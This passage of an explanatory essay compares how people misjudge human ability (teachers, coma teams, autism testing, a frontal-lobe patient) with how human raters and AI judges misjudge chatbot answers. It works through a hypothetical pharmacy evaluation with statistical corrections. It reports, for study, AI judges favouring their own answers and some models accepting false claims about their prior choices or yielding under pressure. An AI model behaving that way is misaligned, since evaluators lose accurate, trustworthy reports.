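| Personal acquaintance | Intelligence test | 0.29 | 59% |
| Brief observation | Various outcomes | 0.39 | 63% |
| Five months or more of teaching | IQ at age 11 | 0.69 | 74% |

The teachers had several advantages over the other judges. They saw the children solve problems, learn words and deal with other children day after day, so their impressions came close to an informal test. They were also trained in the method, and averaging the judgments of at least three teachers removed some individual error.

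The teachers' ratings could have reflected something other than intelligence, such as how educated a child's parents were. When Dunkel and Murphy adjusted for parental education, social status, attractiveness and general personality, the rating still explained another 6% of the variation in IQ at 11, compared with 47% on its own. But the personality and attractiveness measures came from the same teachers' descriptions, so adjusting for them may have removed some of what the teachers had correctly noticed. Teachers' expectations might also have made the children cleverer, but Dunkel and Murphy cite a review that found such effects to be small and short-lived.

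The ratings improved on predictions from an intelligence test alone. Most of the children had taken such a test at age four, and both the test (standardised coefficient 0.52) and the rating (0.33) helped predict IQ at 11. When both were in the analysis, the rating significantly predicted verbal scores on the American college admission test and years of education, but the early test did not. A four-year-old may be shy or tired on the day of a test, whereas the teachers had seen the same child on many other days.

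An impression can influence decisions much more than its accuracy warrants. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues tested the intelligence of 729 people, who then went speed dating and rated each other. People with higher scores did seem more intelligent to their dates, but only perceived intelligence was associated with being more attractive as a partner.

### Patients who seem to be unconscious

Mistakes about ability can be much more serious in hospitals. After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and sleep and wake at regular times but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this the *vegetative state* or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Others are *minimally conscious*, meaning they follow an object with their eyes or obey a command, but only sometimes. Minimally conscious patients have a better chance of recovery and can probably feel pain, so the diagnosis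 affects pain relief and decisions about ending life support.

Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, compared two ways of diagnosing these states in 103 Belgian patients. One was the consensus of the doctors, nurses and therapists who saw the patient every day. The other was a single examination with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which covers hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The scale sets out how to test each response and when to count it. For example, a patient counts as following a command only if they make the right movement in at least three of four attempts. One clear sign of awareness is enough for a diagnosis of minimal consciousness.

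The teams had agreed that 44 patients were vegetative. The scale detected signs of consciousness in 18 of them, or 41%. The signs that teams missed most often were eye movements, such as following or fixing on an object. At least one team member disagreed about the diagnosis of another 18 patients, and 16 of those showed signs of consciousness. The dissenting members may have noticed real signs, but Schnakers and colleagues did not record who disagreed or why.

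These professionals were experienced and saw the patients daily, so neither unfamiliarity nor lack of interest explains their mistakes. Agreement among a whole team did little to prevent such mistakes. Staff can easily miss a brief glance or a small movement during routine care, or dismiss it as a reflex when nobody tries to elicit it again.

The examiners knew each team's diagnosis, which could have encouraged them to look for signs that it was wrong. Requiring repeated responses limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Schnakers and colleagues also report significantly more mistakes with long-term patients (14 of 29) than with recent ones (4 of 15). But an ordinary chi-square test on these small numbers gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

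A later Chinese study, *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), tested 89 patients whose doctors considered them unresponsive, each at least five times within a week. The first test found 22 of them (24.7%) to be minimally conscious. By the last test the number had risen to 34 (38.2%), and one more patient had recovered beyond minimal consciousness. A single standardised test therefore missed about a third of the minimally conscious patients in this group. The patients' alertness varied from day to day, and the examiners sometimes switched to things with personal meaning for the patient, which can draw out responses that neutral objects don't.

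Wang and colleagues used each patient's best result as the diagnosis. That makes sense for a patient who is conscious only some of the time, but repeated testing also makes a false positive more likely. If a test wrongly detected consciousness in 2% of unconscious patients, and the errors were independent, at least one of five tests would do so in almost 10%. Researchers have no independent way to know which patients were conscious, so the 38.2% may include a few false positives.

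### Doctors who disagree about competence

Teams in the coma studies reached a shared opinion before anyone compared it with a test. When doctors judge separately, their opinions can differ widely. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, had five specialists, including a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anaesthetist, interview the same 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. After each unstructured interview, the specialist rated from 0 to 100 how well the patient could understand medical information, weigh risks and benefits, reason about the options and express a choice. In Italy, as elsewhere, consent to treatment is valid only if the patient has these abilities.

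The five specialists' ratings varied greatly and had little or no relation to the patients' scores on a new standardised interview covering the same four abilities. The new interview agreed well with an established one. Di Fazio and colleagues conclude that doctors should not assess competence by judgment alone.

However, each specialist discussed a treatment from their own field, so the geriatrician and the anaesthetist were partly asking about different decisions, and a patient may well understand one treatment better than another. The researchers also developed the new interview themselves, and agreement between two standardised interviews doesn't prove that either identifies the patients who would decide sensibly in real life.

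### Fluent speech with low test scores

The coma patients seemed less able than they were because they could hardly express themselves. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can seem more able than they are. Many are sociable and talkative, have a good vocabulary and tell stories in a lively way, but the group's average IQ is about 60, compared with 100 for the general population. They have particular difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks, and most adults need help with money and other everyday matters.

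Early researchers took this as evidence that language can develop almost normally while other abilities do not. Later, more cautious studies found that language in Williams syndrome is usually weaker than among other people of the same age and only looks intact beside the severe spatial difficulties. Even specialists had at first overestimated the ability behind the fluent speech, and a listener in a short conversation has no reason to test spatial ability with a block pattern.

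### Autistic people and the choice of test

A test result can also depend heavily on which test someone takes. Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007) gave 38 autistic children two intelligence tests, the Wechsler scales and Raven's Progressive Matrices. The Wechsler scales combine many tasks, several of which require the child to understand spoken questions and answer aloud. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the child sees a pattern with a missing piece and chooses the piece that completes it. This takes hardly any language.

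Autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's test than on the Wechsler scales, and some scored more than 70 points higher. Children who weren't autistic had no such gap. Later studies found smaller differences in some groups of autistic people, so the 30-point gap is not a general rule.

An examiner with only the Wechsler result might have concluded that some of these children could not reason well, when their trouble was with the form of the questions. Treating the Raven's result as the true one would be just as hasty, because the Wechsler scales may better predict how a child will cope with a lesson that is mostly talk. Most children get similar results on both tests, so the choice between them matters little, but a single score didn't show what the autistic children could and couldn't do.

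### A patient who passed the tests

In 1985, the neurologists Eslinger and Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests and did well on tests meant to detect frontal damage. In conversation he was articulate and could discuss moral and financial problems sensibly. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt after a reckless business venture, and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

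EVR's family and employers, who had seen how he behaved over months, had a better idea of his abilities than the examiners did. In a test, the examiner sets the problem and tells the patient when to begin and stop. EVR could solve problems under those conditions, but at home he had to decide which problem to work on and how much time to spend on it.

His case doesn't prove that such an ability is beyond testing. Shallice and Burgess (1991) sent three patients with frontal damage and good scores on most standard tests to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules. The patients broke rules and left errands undone far more often than healthy people did. The standard tests had missed the problem because they left out the planning that the errand test required.

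### What carries over to AI

Someone who tries out a chatbot for 20 minutes is conducting an unstructured interview, choosing questions as they go, asking different systems different things and keeping no score. The research on people gives good reason to expect that they will form a clear opinion even if the answers told them little, and that a warning about attractive presentation will not be enough to protect them. If they already have relevant test results, a chat could make their judgment worse by diluting those results with less useful information. No experiment described here has tested this dilution effect with AI systems.

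Long observation should also be useful when users, like the preschool teachers, can see whether the work succeeded. This is true of a programmer who runs a system's code every day, but not of someone who reads its summaries without ever opening the original documents.

The cases of coma patients and autistic children show why one failed test is weak evidence of inability, and the same applies to AI. A system may fail because of an unclear instruction or an awkward answer format and succeed when the evaluator changes it. But the best of several attempts shows only whether a system can solve a problem, while the average shows how reliably it does. A system that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, but a user who asks once has only a 20% chance of getting a solution.

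Other findings don't carry over to AI so easily, because they depend on how people are built. Clear articulation is some evidence of a person's intelligence, but a speech program can read out the answers of a weak model and a strong one in the same voice. EVR was also unusual, because most people with his test scores can run their own lives. Psychologists can normally infer that ability from the scores, but nobody can assume the same link in an AI system. It might do very well on short, clearly defined tasks and poorly on a project that lasts for weeks, without any injury to explain the difference.

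The same difficulty affects tests that psychologists designed for people. An IQ of 120 means someone scored higher than about 91% of people of the same age. The score helps predict how well they will do on other tasks because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Some parts of an IQ test also work only because of human limits. Repeating a long series of digits strains a person's memory, but a computer can store millions of them. A large vocabulary suggests that a person learns readily from what they read and hear, but a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, possibly including the test questions and their answers.

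Psychologists who compare groups of people check for *measurement invariance*, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in each group. The autistic children's results suggest that invariance can fail even between groups of children. There is much less reason to assume it holds between people and language models. A system that answers 90% of the questions on a human test can answer questions like those in that format. To find out whether it can also do the other things a person with that score could do, evaluators have to test it on those tasks.

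## How to set up and correct an evaluation by human raters

Software can mark some of these tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, but a person usually has to read a free-form answer, and surface cues can then affect the verdict again. Evaluators can block many of these cues beforehand. They can also measure the errors that raters still make, using a sample of verified answers, and correct the result for them.

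Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants to choose between two chatbots, A and B, for pharmacists' questions about doses. It randomly draws 1,000 past questions for A and another 1,000 for B. Its raters, all qualified pharmacists, then accept or reject each answer. (The pharmacy and all its numbers are invented.)

### The claim and the answer key

If the pharmacy asks its raters which system is "better", some will think of accuracy and others of clarity or friendliness. So before collecting any answers, it writes down a narrower claim to test, which is that one system answers a larger share of the dosing questions correctly than the other. This gives raters less room to reward a pleasant manner and stops the pharmacy from picking a flattering measure afterwards. But the result won't show which system pharmacists find easier to understand.

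The tasks must also measure the same thing on both sides of the comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compares how often language models make unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists after different follow-up prompts. One prompt allowed the models to treat the invented thing as if it existed, so a model that described it was only following instructions. Crayton argues that no correction of the scores can make the comparison with a neutral prompt fair.

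Scoring answers against an answer key keeps every surface cue from affecting the score, because whether a drug dose is correct, for example, doesn't depend on how the answer looks. Without a key, raters can miss errors. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

Keys take a lot of expert time, though. If a senior pharmacist needs half an hour to verify an answer, all 2,000 would take her 1,000 hours. The pharmacy has her verify 200 randomly drawn answers from each system, which takes 200 hours, and leaves the other 800 from each to the raters alone. Keys also work best for questions with definite answers. A system could do well on those and still give poor advice on whether to treat a frail patient at all.

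### Blinding and shuffling

The pharmacy removes the systems' names and any sentence in which a system identifies itself, then shuffles all 2,000 answers. If raters saw A's answers on Monday and B's on Friday, practice or fatigue would become a confound. Raters also shouldn't know which answers are keyed, because they might take more care over those, which would make their other verdicts look more reliable than they are.

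Blinding keeps reputation and source labels from influencing raters' judgments, and it takes very little effort. Labels can matter a good deal. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers judged fallacious arguments less harshly when they were labelled as human.

But style can reveal who wrote an answer even when the name is removed. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that people could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones in two kinds of task. With no bias towards saying "human" or "AI", they would have been right about 75% of the time in one and 71% in the other.

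Something similar happens with *AI judges*, language models that grade answers in place of people. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. When the researchers repeated part of the test with the names visible, this preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The preference therefore seems to come from the answers themselves, perhaps their style or the kind of evidence they use.

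The pharmacy can check whether its blinding worked by asking raters at the end to guess which system wrote a few of the answers. If they often guess correctly, they may still be reacting to a system they know.

### Matching the format

The pharmacy displays every answer as plain text, without headings, bold type or emoji, and hides any reasoning traces. It shows each answer all at once because, on compar:IA, the same texts won far more often when they appeared gradually.

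Converting an answer to plain text can also make it hard to read. A table of doses by body weight may become a string of numbers, and a rater might then reject a correct answer. The pharmacy could instead have an editor put every answer into the same template, but the senior pharmacist would have to check a sample for editing mistakes, such as changed doses or missing warnings.

Asking the systems to write in plain text from the start is easier, but then the pharmacy is testing them under conditions its staff won't use. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026) restricted five models to plain text and acknowledges that this may affect how they express their answers and so introduce its own bias.

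Length is much harder to equalise, because cutting an answer usually removes claims and padding it adds some. Expressions of doubt can also be part of the content. For example, "check this against the patient's kidney function" is useful advice when the dose depends on it. The pharmacy therefore doesn't change the length of answers or the doubts they express.

Matching should work for the cues it removes, but none of the studies described so far tested whether it brings people's verdicts closer to an answer key. Style control, which adjusts for formatting after the vote, has not clearly brought verdicts closer to the key.

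### Time, tools and the rater's own answer

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. A pharmacy evaluating AI answers, for example, gives its raters a drug reference and a calculator, allows 15 minutes per answer, and pays by the hour because paying per answer encourages raters to rush. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 answers take 500 hours, compared with 100 hours at three minutes each.

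The extra time plausibly improves the verdicts, but the evidence is indirect. Chiang and colleagues' experts, who searched for the facts, gave the stronger model more wins than ordinary voters did. But they were also graduate students judging other people's questions, so the difference may not be due to the search. Tools don't guarantee correct verdicts either, since the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code but still accepted many wrong programs.

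The pharmacy could also have raters work out the dose before they see the system's answer, so that its wording can't influence their first judgment. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a related procedure using ten datasets and more than 41,000 decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. They compared two ways of combining people with AI. In one, a person decided after seeing the AI's verdict. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person, who also hadn't seen the AI's verdict, settled any disagreement.

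Separate judgments were about 4.5 percentage points more accurate. People who saw the AI's verdict adopted it only 34% of the time when it contradicted their own first judgment and was right.

When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgments were about 12 points less accurate than advice. In those disagreements, the second person rejected the AI's wrong verdict only 47% of the time, whereas people who had seen it kept their own correct judgment 80% of the time. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, so working alone protects raters from persuasive wording but not from making the same mistake. The pharmacy's raters should therefore write down their own dose first and look up the answer whenever the system's dose differs.

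### Correctness before preference

The raters score correctness first and can't change that score afterwards. They then say how much they like the answer. This order should limit the halo effect.

The raters judge correctness using a rubric, which lists what to check in each answer. For one question, the list is the right drug, dose, interval and dose reduction for poor kidney function. An answer with any item wrong is marked wrong. Writing a rubric for every question takes time. A rubric may also leave out a correct answer that nobody anticipated, so raters can refer an answer to the senior pharmacist.

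The best evidence for rubrics comes from job interviews, where structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. Removing the rubric made little difference to AI judges in a test by Ansari and colleagues on 100 questions. The judges ordered 91.5% of the answer pairs the same way, and their preference for their own answers rose from 1.22 to 1.26 positions. But the questions in that rubric were broad, such as how factually accurate a response was on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge can answer those from a general impression, which is harder with a specific question, such as whether the answer includes "every 12 hours".

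### Polished errors and plain correct answers

In ordinary samples, the more polished answers may also be more accurate, in which case raters who judge by polish will seem competent. To detect these raters, the pharmacy adds test answers in which polish and accuracy conflict. It multiplies the dose by ten in a confident, well-organised answer, and it rewrites a correct answer as one awkward sentence. A rater who accepts the first and rejects the second isn't checking the dose.

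Raters may trust polish less if they practice on answers that are polished but wrong and are then told how they did. Silva and colleagues retrained people to associate ease of reading with falsehood, but only in a laboratory and with simple statements.

The pharmacy should keep these answers out of the sample it uses to estimate accuracy, because they are deliberately unusual. Crayton's study, for example, compared an automatic scorer with an AI judge in two samples. In one made up largely of difficult responses, the judge found that 66.7% of the claims the scorer flagged after a neutral prompt were unsupported. In a balanced sample, the figure was 95.8%. The samples were small, but someone who had only the difficult one would have thought the scorer much worse than it was.

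### Correcting the accepted share

The raters accept 80% of A's 800 unkeyed answers and 72% of B's. A's lead of 8 points has a 95% interval of 3.8 to 12.2, so it looks secure. The keyed answers give the opposite order:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 133 of 140 | 132 of 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 33 of 60 | 10 of 50 |
| All keyed answers accepted | 83% | 71% |
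| Keyed answers that are correct | 70% | 75% |

On these answers, raters overstate A's accuracy by 13 points and understate B's by 4. Because the pharmacy drew them at random and the raters didn't know which they were, it can expect similar errors on the unkeyed answers. It therefore takes the accepted share of the unkeyed answers, $p$, and adds the difference between the true share $t$ and the accepted share $a$ of the keyed ones:

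$$\hat\theta = p + (t - a)$$

The correction gives 80 + (70 − 83) = 67% for A and 72 + (75 − 71) = 76% for B, so B now ranks above A. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the general version of this method, which uses a small verified sample to correct a large number of predictions from a machine-learning system. Here, the pharmacy raters' judgments take the place of those predictions.

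To calculate the standard errors, the pharmacy gives each keyed answer a value $d$, which is 1 if the answer is correct but rejected, −1 if it is wrong but accepted, and 0 if the raters got it right. The average of $d$ is the correction, and its variance $s_d^2$ shows how uncertain the correction is. With $N$ = 800 unkeyed and $n$ = 200 keyed answers,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

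A has 7 values of 1 and 33 of −1, so the average is −0.13, the average square is 0.20 and the variance is 0.20 − 0.13² = 0.183. B has 18 values of 1 and 10 of −1, which gives an average of 0.04 and a variance of 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.138. Therefore

$$SE_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{800} + \frac{0.183}{200}} = 0.033, \qquad SE_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.202}{800} + \frac{0.138}{200}} = 0.031$$

The two standard errors are 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points. The standard error of B's 9-point lead is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 17.9 points and barely excludes zero.

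Most of the uncertainty comes from the keyed sample. Doubling the keyed answers from 200 to 400 would cut A's standard error from 3.3 to 2.6 points, while increasing the unkeyed answers from 800 to 8,000 would cut it only to 3.1. The pharmacy could also have given both systems the same questions and compared them question by question. That usually narrows the interval, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

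### Other corrections of the same data

The pharmacy could have estimated accuracy from the keyed answers alone, which would have given 70% and 75% with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.1 points. For A, the raters' 800 extra verdicts therefore made the estimate slightly less precise. The raters make so many mistakes that adding their verdicts at full weight adds more noise than information.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by choosing a weight $\lambda$ for the verdicts from the data:

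$$\hat\theta = t + \lambda\,(p - a)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the correction above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the unkeyed answers. For the pharmacy, the best weights are about 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B.

An older formula, by Rogan and Gladen (1978), uses the share of correct answers that raters accept ($H$) and the false acceptance rate ($F$). If the true accuracy is $\theta$, raters accept $\theta H + (1-\theta)F$ of all answers, and solving for $\theta$ gives

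$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - F}{H - F}$$

For A, $H$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.55. For B, they are 0.88 and 0.20.

| Method | A | B | B's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 72% | −8 (−12.2 to −3.8) |
| Keyed answers alone | 70% | 75% | 5 (−3.7 to 13.7) |
| True minus accepted share | 67% | 76% | 9 (0.1 to 17.9) |
| Weighted correction | 68.6% | 75.5% | 6.9 (−0.6 to 14.4) |
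| Rogan and Gladen | 62.5% | 76.5% | 14 (−3 to 31) |

B comes out ahead under all four methods that use the key, but only one method's interval excludes zero. If the pharmacy tried all four and published only that one, it would overstate its evidence. It should choose a method before it sees the results, and the weighted correction is the best choice for a random sample because it has the narrowest interval. The pharmacy can reasonably conclude that A's apparent lead is an artefact of the ratings and that B is probably more accurate, but it would need more keyed answers to be sure.

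Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that Rogan and Gladen's formula has the advantage of still working when the keyed sample has a different share of correct answers from the rest, as long as $H$ and $F$ are the same in both. An evaluator could therefore key extra wrong answers to measure $F$ more precisely. If they are unusually polished, however, the estimate of $F$ will be too high, and the formula won't correct the error.

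Lee and colleagues also explain why the same raters can overstate one system's accuracy and understate another's. Rejecting correct answers lowers the accepted share, and accepting wrong answers raises it. These errors cancel out when the system's accuracy is $F/(1-H+F)$, where $H$ is the share of correct answers that raters accept and $F$ is the share of wrong answers they accept. For A, this is 92%, so raters overstate its accuracy if it is below 92%. For B, it is 62.5%, and raters understate B's accuracy because it is higher than that.

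### One correction for both systems

To save money, the pharmacy might combine all 400 keyed answers and use the same $H$ and $F$ for both systems. With the combined values, $H = 0.91$ and $F = 0.39$, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 78% for A and 63% for B. This is worse than no correction, because using the same rates for both systems divides the raw gap by $H - F$, which increases A's mistaken lead from 8 points to 15.

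*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real models that applying a shared correction to two models' scores can increase the error. Two AI judges graded answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A shared correction increased its deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A weighted correction that used separate keyed answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

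Fiedler recommends first checking $H - F$ for each system. Any correction will be unreliable if the value is low, and the systems can't share a correction if their values differ. The pharmacy's values are 0.40 for A and 0.68 for B, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.10 to 0.46, so each system needs its own correction. If the values look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better result.

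A single accuracy figure for the raters would not have revealed the problem. The pharmacy's raters were right about 332 of the 400 keyed answers, or 83%, which sounds acceptable. In Crayton's study, the automatic scorer agreed well with an AI judge overall (F1 = 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. The difference between two prompts was 9.3 points by the scorer's labels and 2.3 by the judge's. Crayton tried a correction based on 48 verified responses per prompt, but the 95% interval for one corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points. The judge was a language model, so its verdicts aren't a true answer key.

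### Discrimination and readiness to accept

*Signal detection theory* separates how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily they accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some feeling of correctness, which is stronger on average for right answers but varies along a bell curve for both kinds. The rater accepts an answer if the feeling exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

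$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative $c$ means raters lean towards accepting.

| | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.64 | 0.13 | 1.5 | −0.89 |
| System B | 1.17 | −0.84 | 2.0 | −0.17 |

The main difference is that raters accept A's answers much more readily than B's, though they are also somewhat better at telling B's right answers from its wrong ones. The 95% interval for the difference in $c$ is about 0.4 to 1.1, while the interval for the difference in $d'$ is −0.2 to 1.2, which includes zero. If raters had applied the same criterion to A's answers as to B's, with A's $d'$ unchanged, they would have accepted about 28% of A's wrong answers instead of 55%. Readiness to accept therefore accounts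 for 27 of the 35 points between the two false acceptance rates.

The same pharmacists judged both systems without knowing which was which, so something in A's answers must have made them more lenient. Perhaps A sounds more confident. The calculation can't show whether the raters lowered their threshold for A or A's polish made all its answers seem more correct, since both have the same effect on $H$ and $F$.

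The remedy depends on whether raters accept answers too readily or have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Warning raters to be stricter moves their threshold, so they will accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Better tools should increase $d'$, which measures how well raters tell the two apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models that refuse unsafe requests. According to its title, changing the models' instructions affected how readily they refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Instructions to human raters may have a similar limit.

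### Editing one cue at a time

To find out which cue makes raters lenient, the pharmacy can make *edited pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ in only one cue. It suspects A's confident wording, so an editor removes words like "definitely" from A's 60 wrong keyed answers and changes nothing else. For example, "the dose is definitely 40 mg" becomes "the dose is 40 mg". New raters see one version of each answer, chosen at random. No rater sees both, because comparing them would reveal the purpose.

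Since the dose and everything else stay the same, any difference in acceptance beyond chance comes from the wording. If raters accept 55% of the original versions and 40% of the edited ones, the effect is 15 percentage points. But with 60 verdicts on each version, the 95% confidence interval would be about −3 to 33 points. The pharmacy needs around 170 independent verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

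An evaluation that tests the effect of confident wording should edit correct answers as well as wrong ones. If the wording raises acceptance of both by a similar amount on the $z$ scale, it changes only the raters' criterion, which is how readily they accept any answer. If it raises acceptance of wrong answers more, it also makes correct and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

The pharmacy can test two cues together by making four versions of each answer, with and without confident wording and with and without headings. Because the editor decides how often the two cues occur together, this design avoids the problem that Arena's regression had with length and lists, which usually appeared together.

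The edit should change only what it is meant to change. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how fluency affects AI judges by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into a model's reasoning, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, while keeping the final answers the same. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the sentences came at the end and 18.4% when they came at the beginning. Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to less fluent reasoning, but irrelevant sentences also suggest that the writer has lost track of the question, which is a reason to doubt the answer. A cleaner edit would have made the original sentences clumsier without adding new ones.

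### Strict and lenient raters

Some raters reject answers with small omissions that others accept. These differences in *severity* become a confound if strict raters judge more of one system's answers. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 90% of answers and a strict one accepts 60%, whichever system wrote them. If the lenient rater judges two thirds of system A's answers and one third of system B's, and the strict rater judges the rest, they accept 80% of A's answers and 70% of B's, although the systems are equally good.

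The simplest remedy is to give every rater the same number of answers from each system. Both systems then score 75%. The cost is mostly in planning, unless some raters are qualified to judge only part of the questions. If the numbers come out unequal anyway, an analyst can estimate severity together with the quality of the systems:

$$P(\text{rater } r \text{ accepts an answer from system } s) = \text{sigmoid}(b_s - h_r)$$

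Here $b_s$ is higher for better-rated systems and $h_r$ is higher for stricter raters. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences matter, and the estimates are comparable only if raters' assignments overlap. The model treats each rater as equally strict with both systems, so it corrects for severity but not for a preference for one system's style.

Each rater must also judge the same share of the keyed answers as of the unkeyed ones. If the strictest raters judged most of the keyed answers, the pharmacy would underestimate how much its raters overstate A.

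Severity also makes raw scores hard to compare between judges, but it doesn't affect ranks. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra gave low scores to all answers, including its own, which it scored 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. It still ranked its own answer above the competing one in 93.7% of comparisons.

One rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so 800 verdicts from 8 raters give a less precise estimate of how pharmacists in general would judge than 800 verdicts from 80. The standard errors above do not account for this. An analyst can correct for it by repeatedly drawing a random set of raters from the existing ones, with all their verdicts, and measuring how much the result varies.

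### Choices that raters fail to recognise

The pharmacy also asks raters which of two answers they prefer and why. Their reasons may reveal less than they seem to. In experiments on *choice blindness*, people pick one of two options, the experimenter secretly switches it for the other, and most then explain why they chose the option they had rejected. In an early experiment with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

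Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choices between chatbot answers are switched. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers and then had to justify some of their choices. Four times per rater, the page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Raters failed to report 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

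In one case, a rater was asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose an answer that linked him with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, and Wu counted a switch as noticed only if the rater explicitly objected in the justification. About 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the switches, including nine who never objected during the task but described the switches in a questionnaire afterwards. Some raters may not have wanted to complain to the people paying them. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were random, because someone can have a good reason for a choice and forget a minute later which answer it concerned.

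But the result is a good reason not to treat a convincing justification as proof of a careful choice. A better check is to show raters some pairs again a few days later, with the sides reversed. If they change their choice on 20% of these pairs, and the changes come from random slips at the same rate each time, that rate is about 11%, since 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 is roughly 0.20. Such slips pull every result towards a tie, so a system that would win 70% of comparisons without them will win only about 65%. Collecting more votes will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this bias.

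### AI judges

An AI judge could grade the pharmacy's 2,000 answers in minutes, but AI judges share some of people's biases. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it. Longer answers may have been more complete, but the study had no answer key or finished review by doctors, so we can't tell how much of the gain reflected better answers.

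Visible reasoning can persuade AI judges too. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted 50% of the wrong answers when shown the answers alone and 86% when also shown the reasoning.

Stronger judges reacted differently. When shown the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors. But Sonnet also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. It had become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since its $d'$ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Being stricter raised its accuracy because three quarters of the answers were wrong, and would have lowered it on a set of mostly correct answers.

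AI judges can also accept false statements about which answer they chose. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had stated only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When openly pressured to reconsider, most of the models gave in nearly every time.

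The pharmacy can still use an AI judge if it treats the judge like any other rater. It should choose a judge from a different developer than those of A and B, since Ansari and colleagues found that judges also favoured answers from their own model family. It should hide the reasoning, state each request neutrally and correct the verdicts with separate keyed answers for each system. Fiedler's biology results suggest that even this may fail if the judge can barely tell one system's right answers from its wrong ones.

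### When no key exists

Some questions, such as how to explain a risk to an anxious patient, have no verified answer, but parts of an answer may still be checkable. The pharmacy can verify every dose and interaction that an explanation mentions.

The pharmacy can also create a partial answer key by inserting a known error into an answer that experts consider sound. It then knows the edited version is worse and can count how often raters notice. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the resulting false acceptance rate is only a rough guide to the real one.

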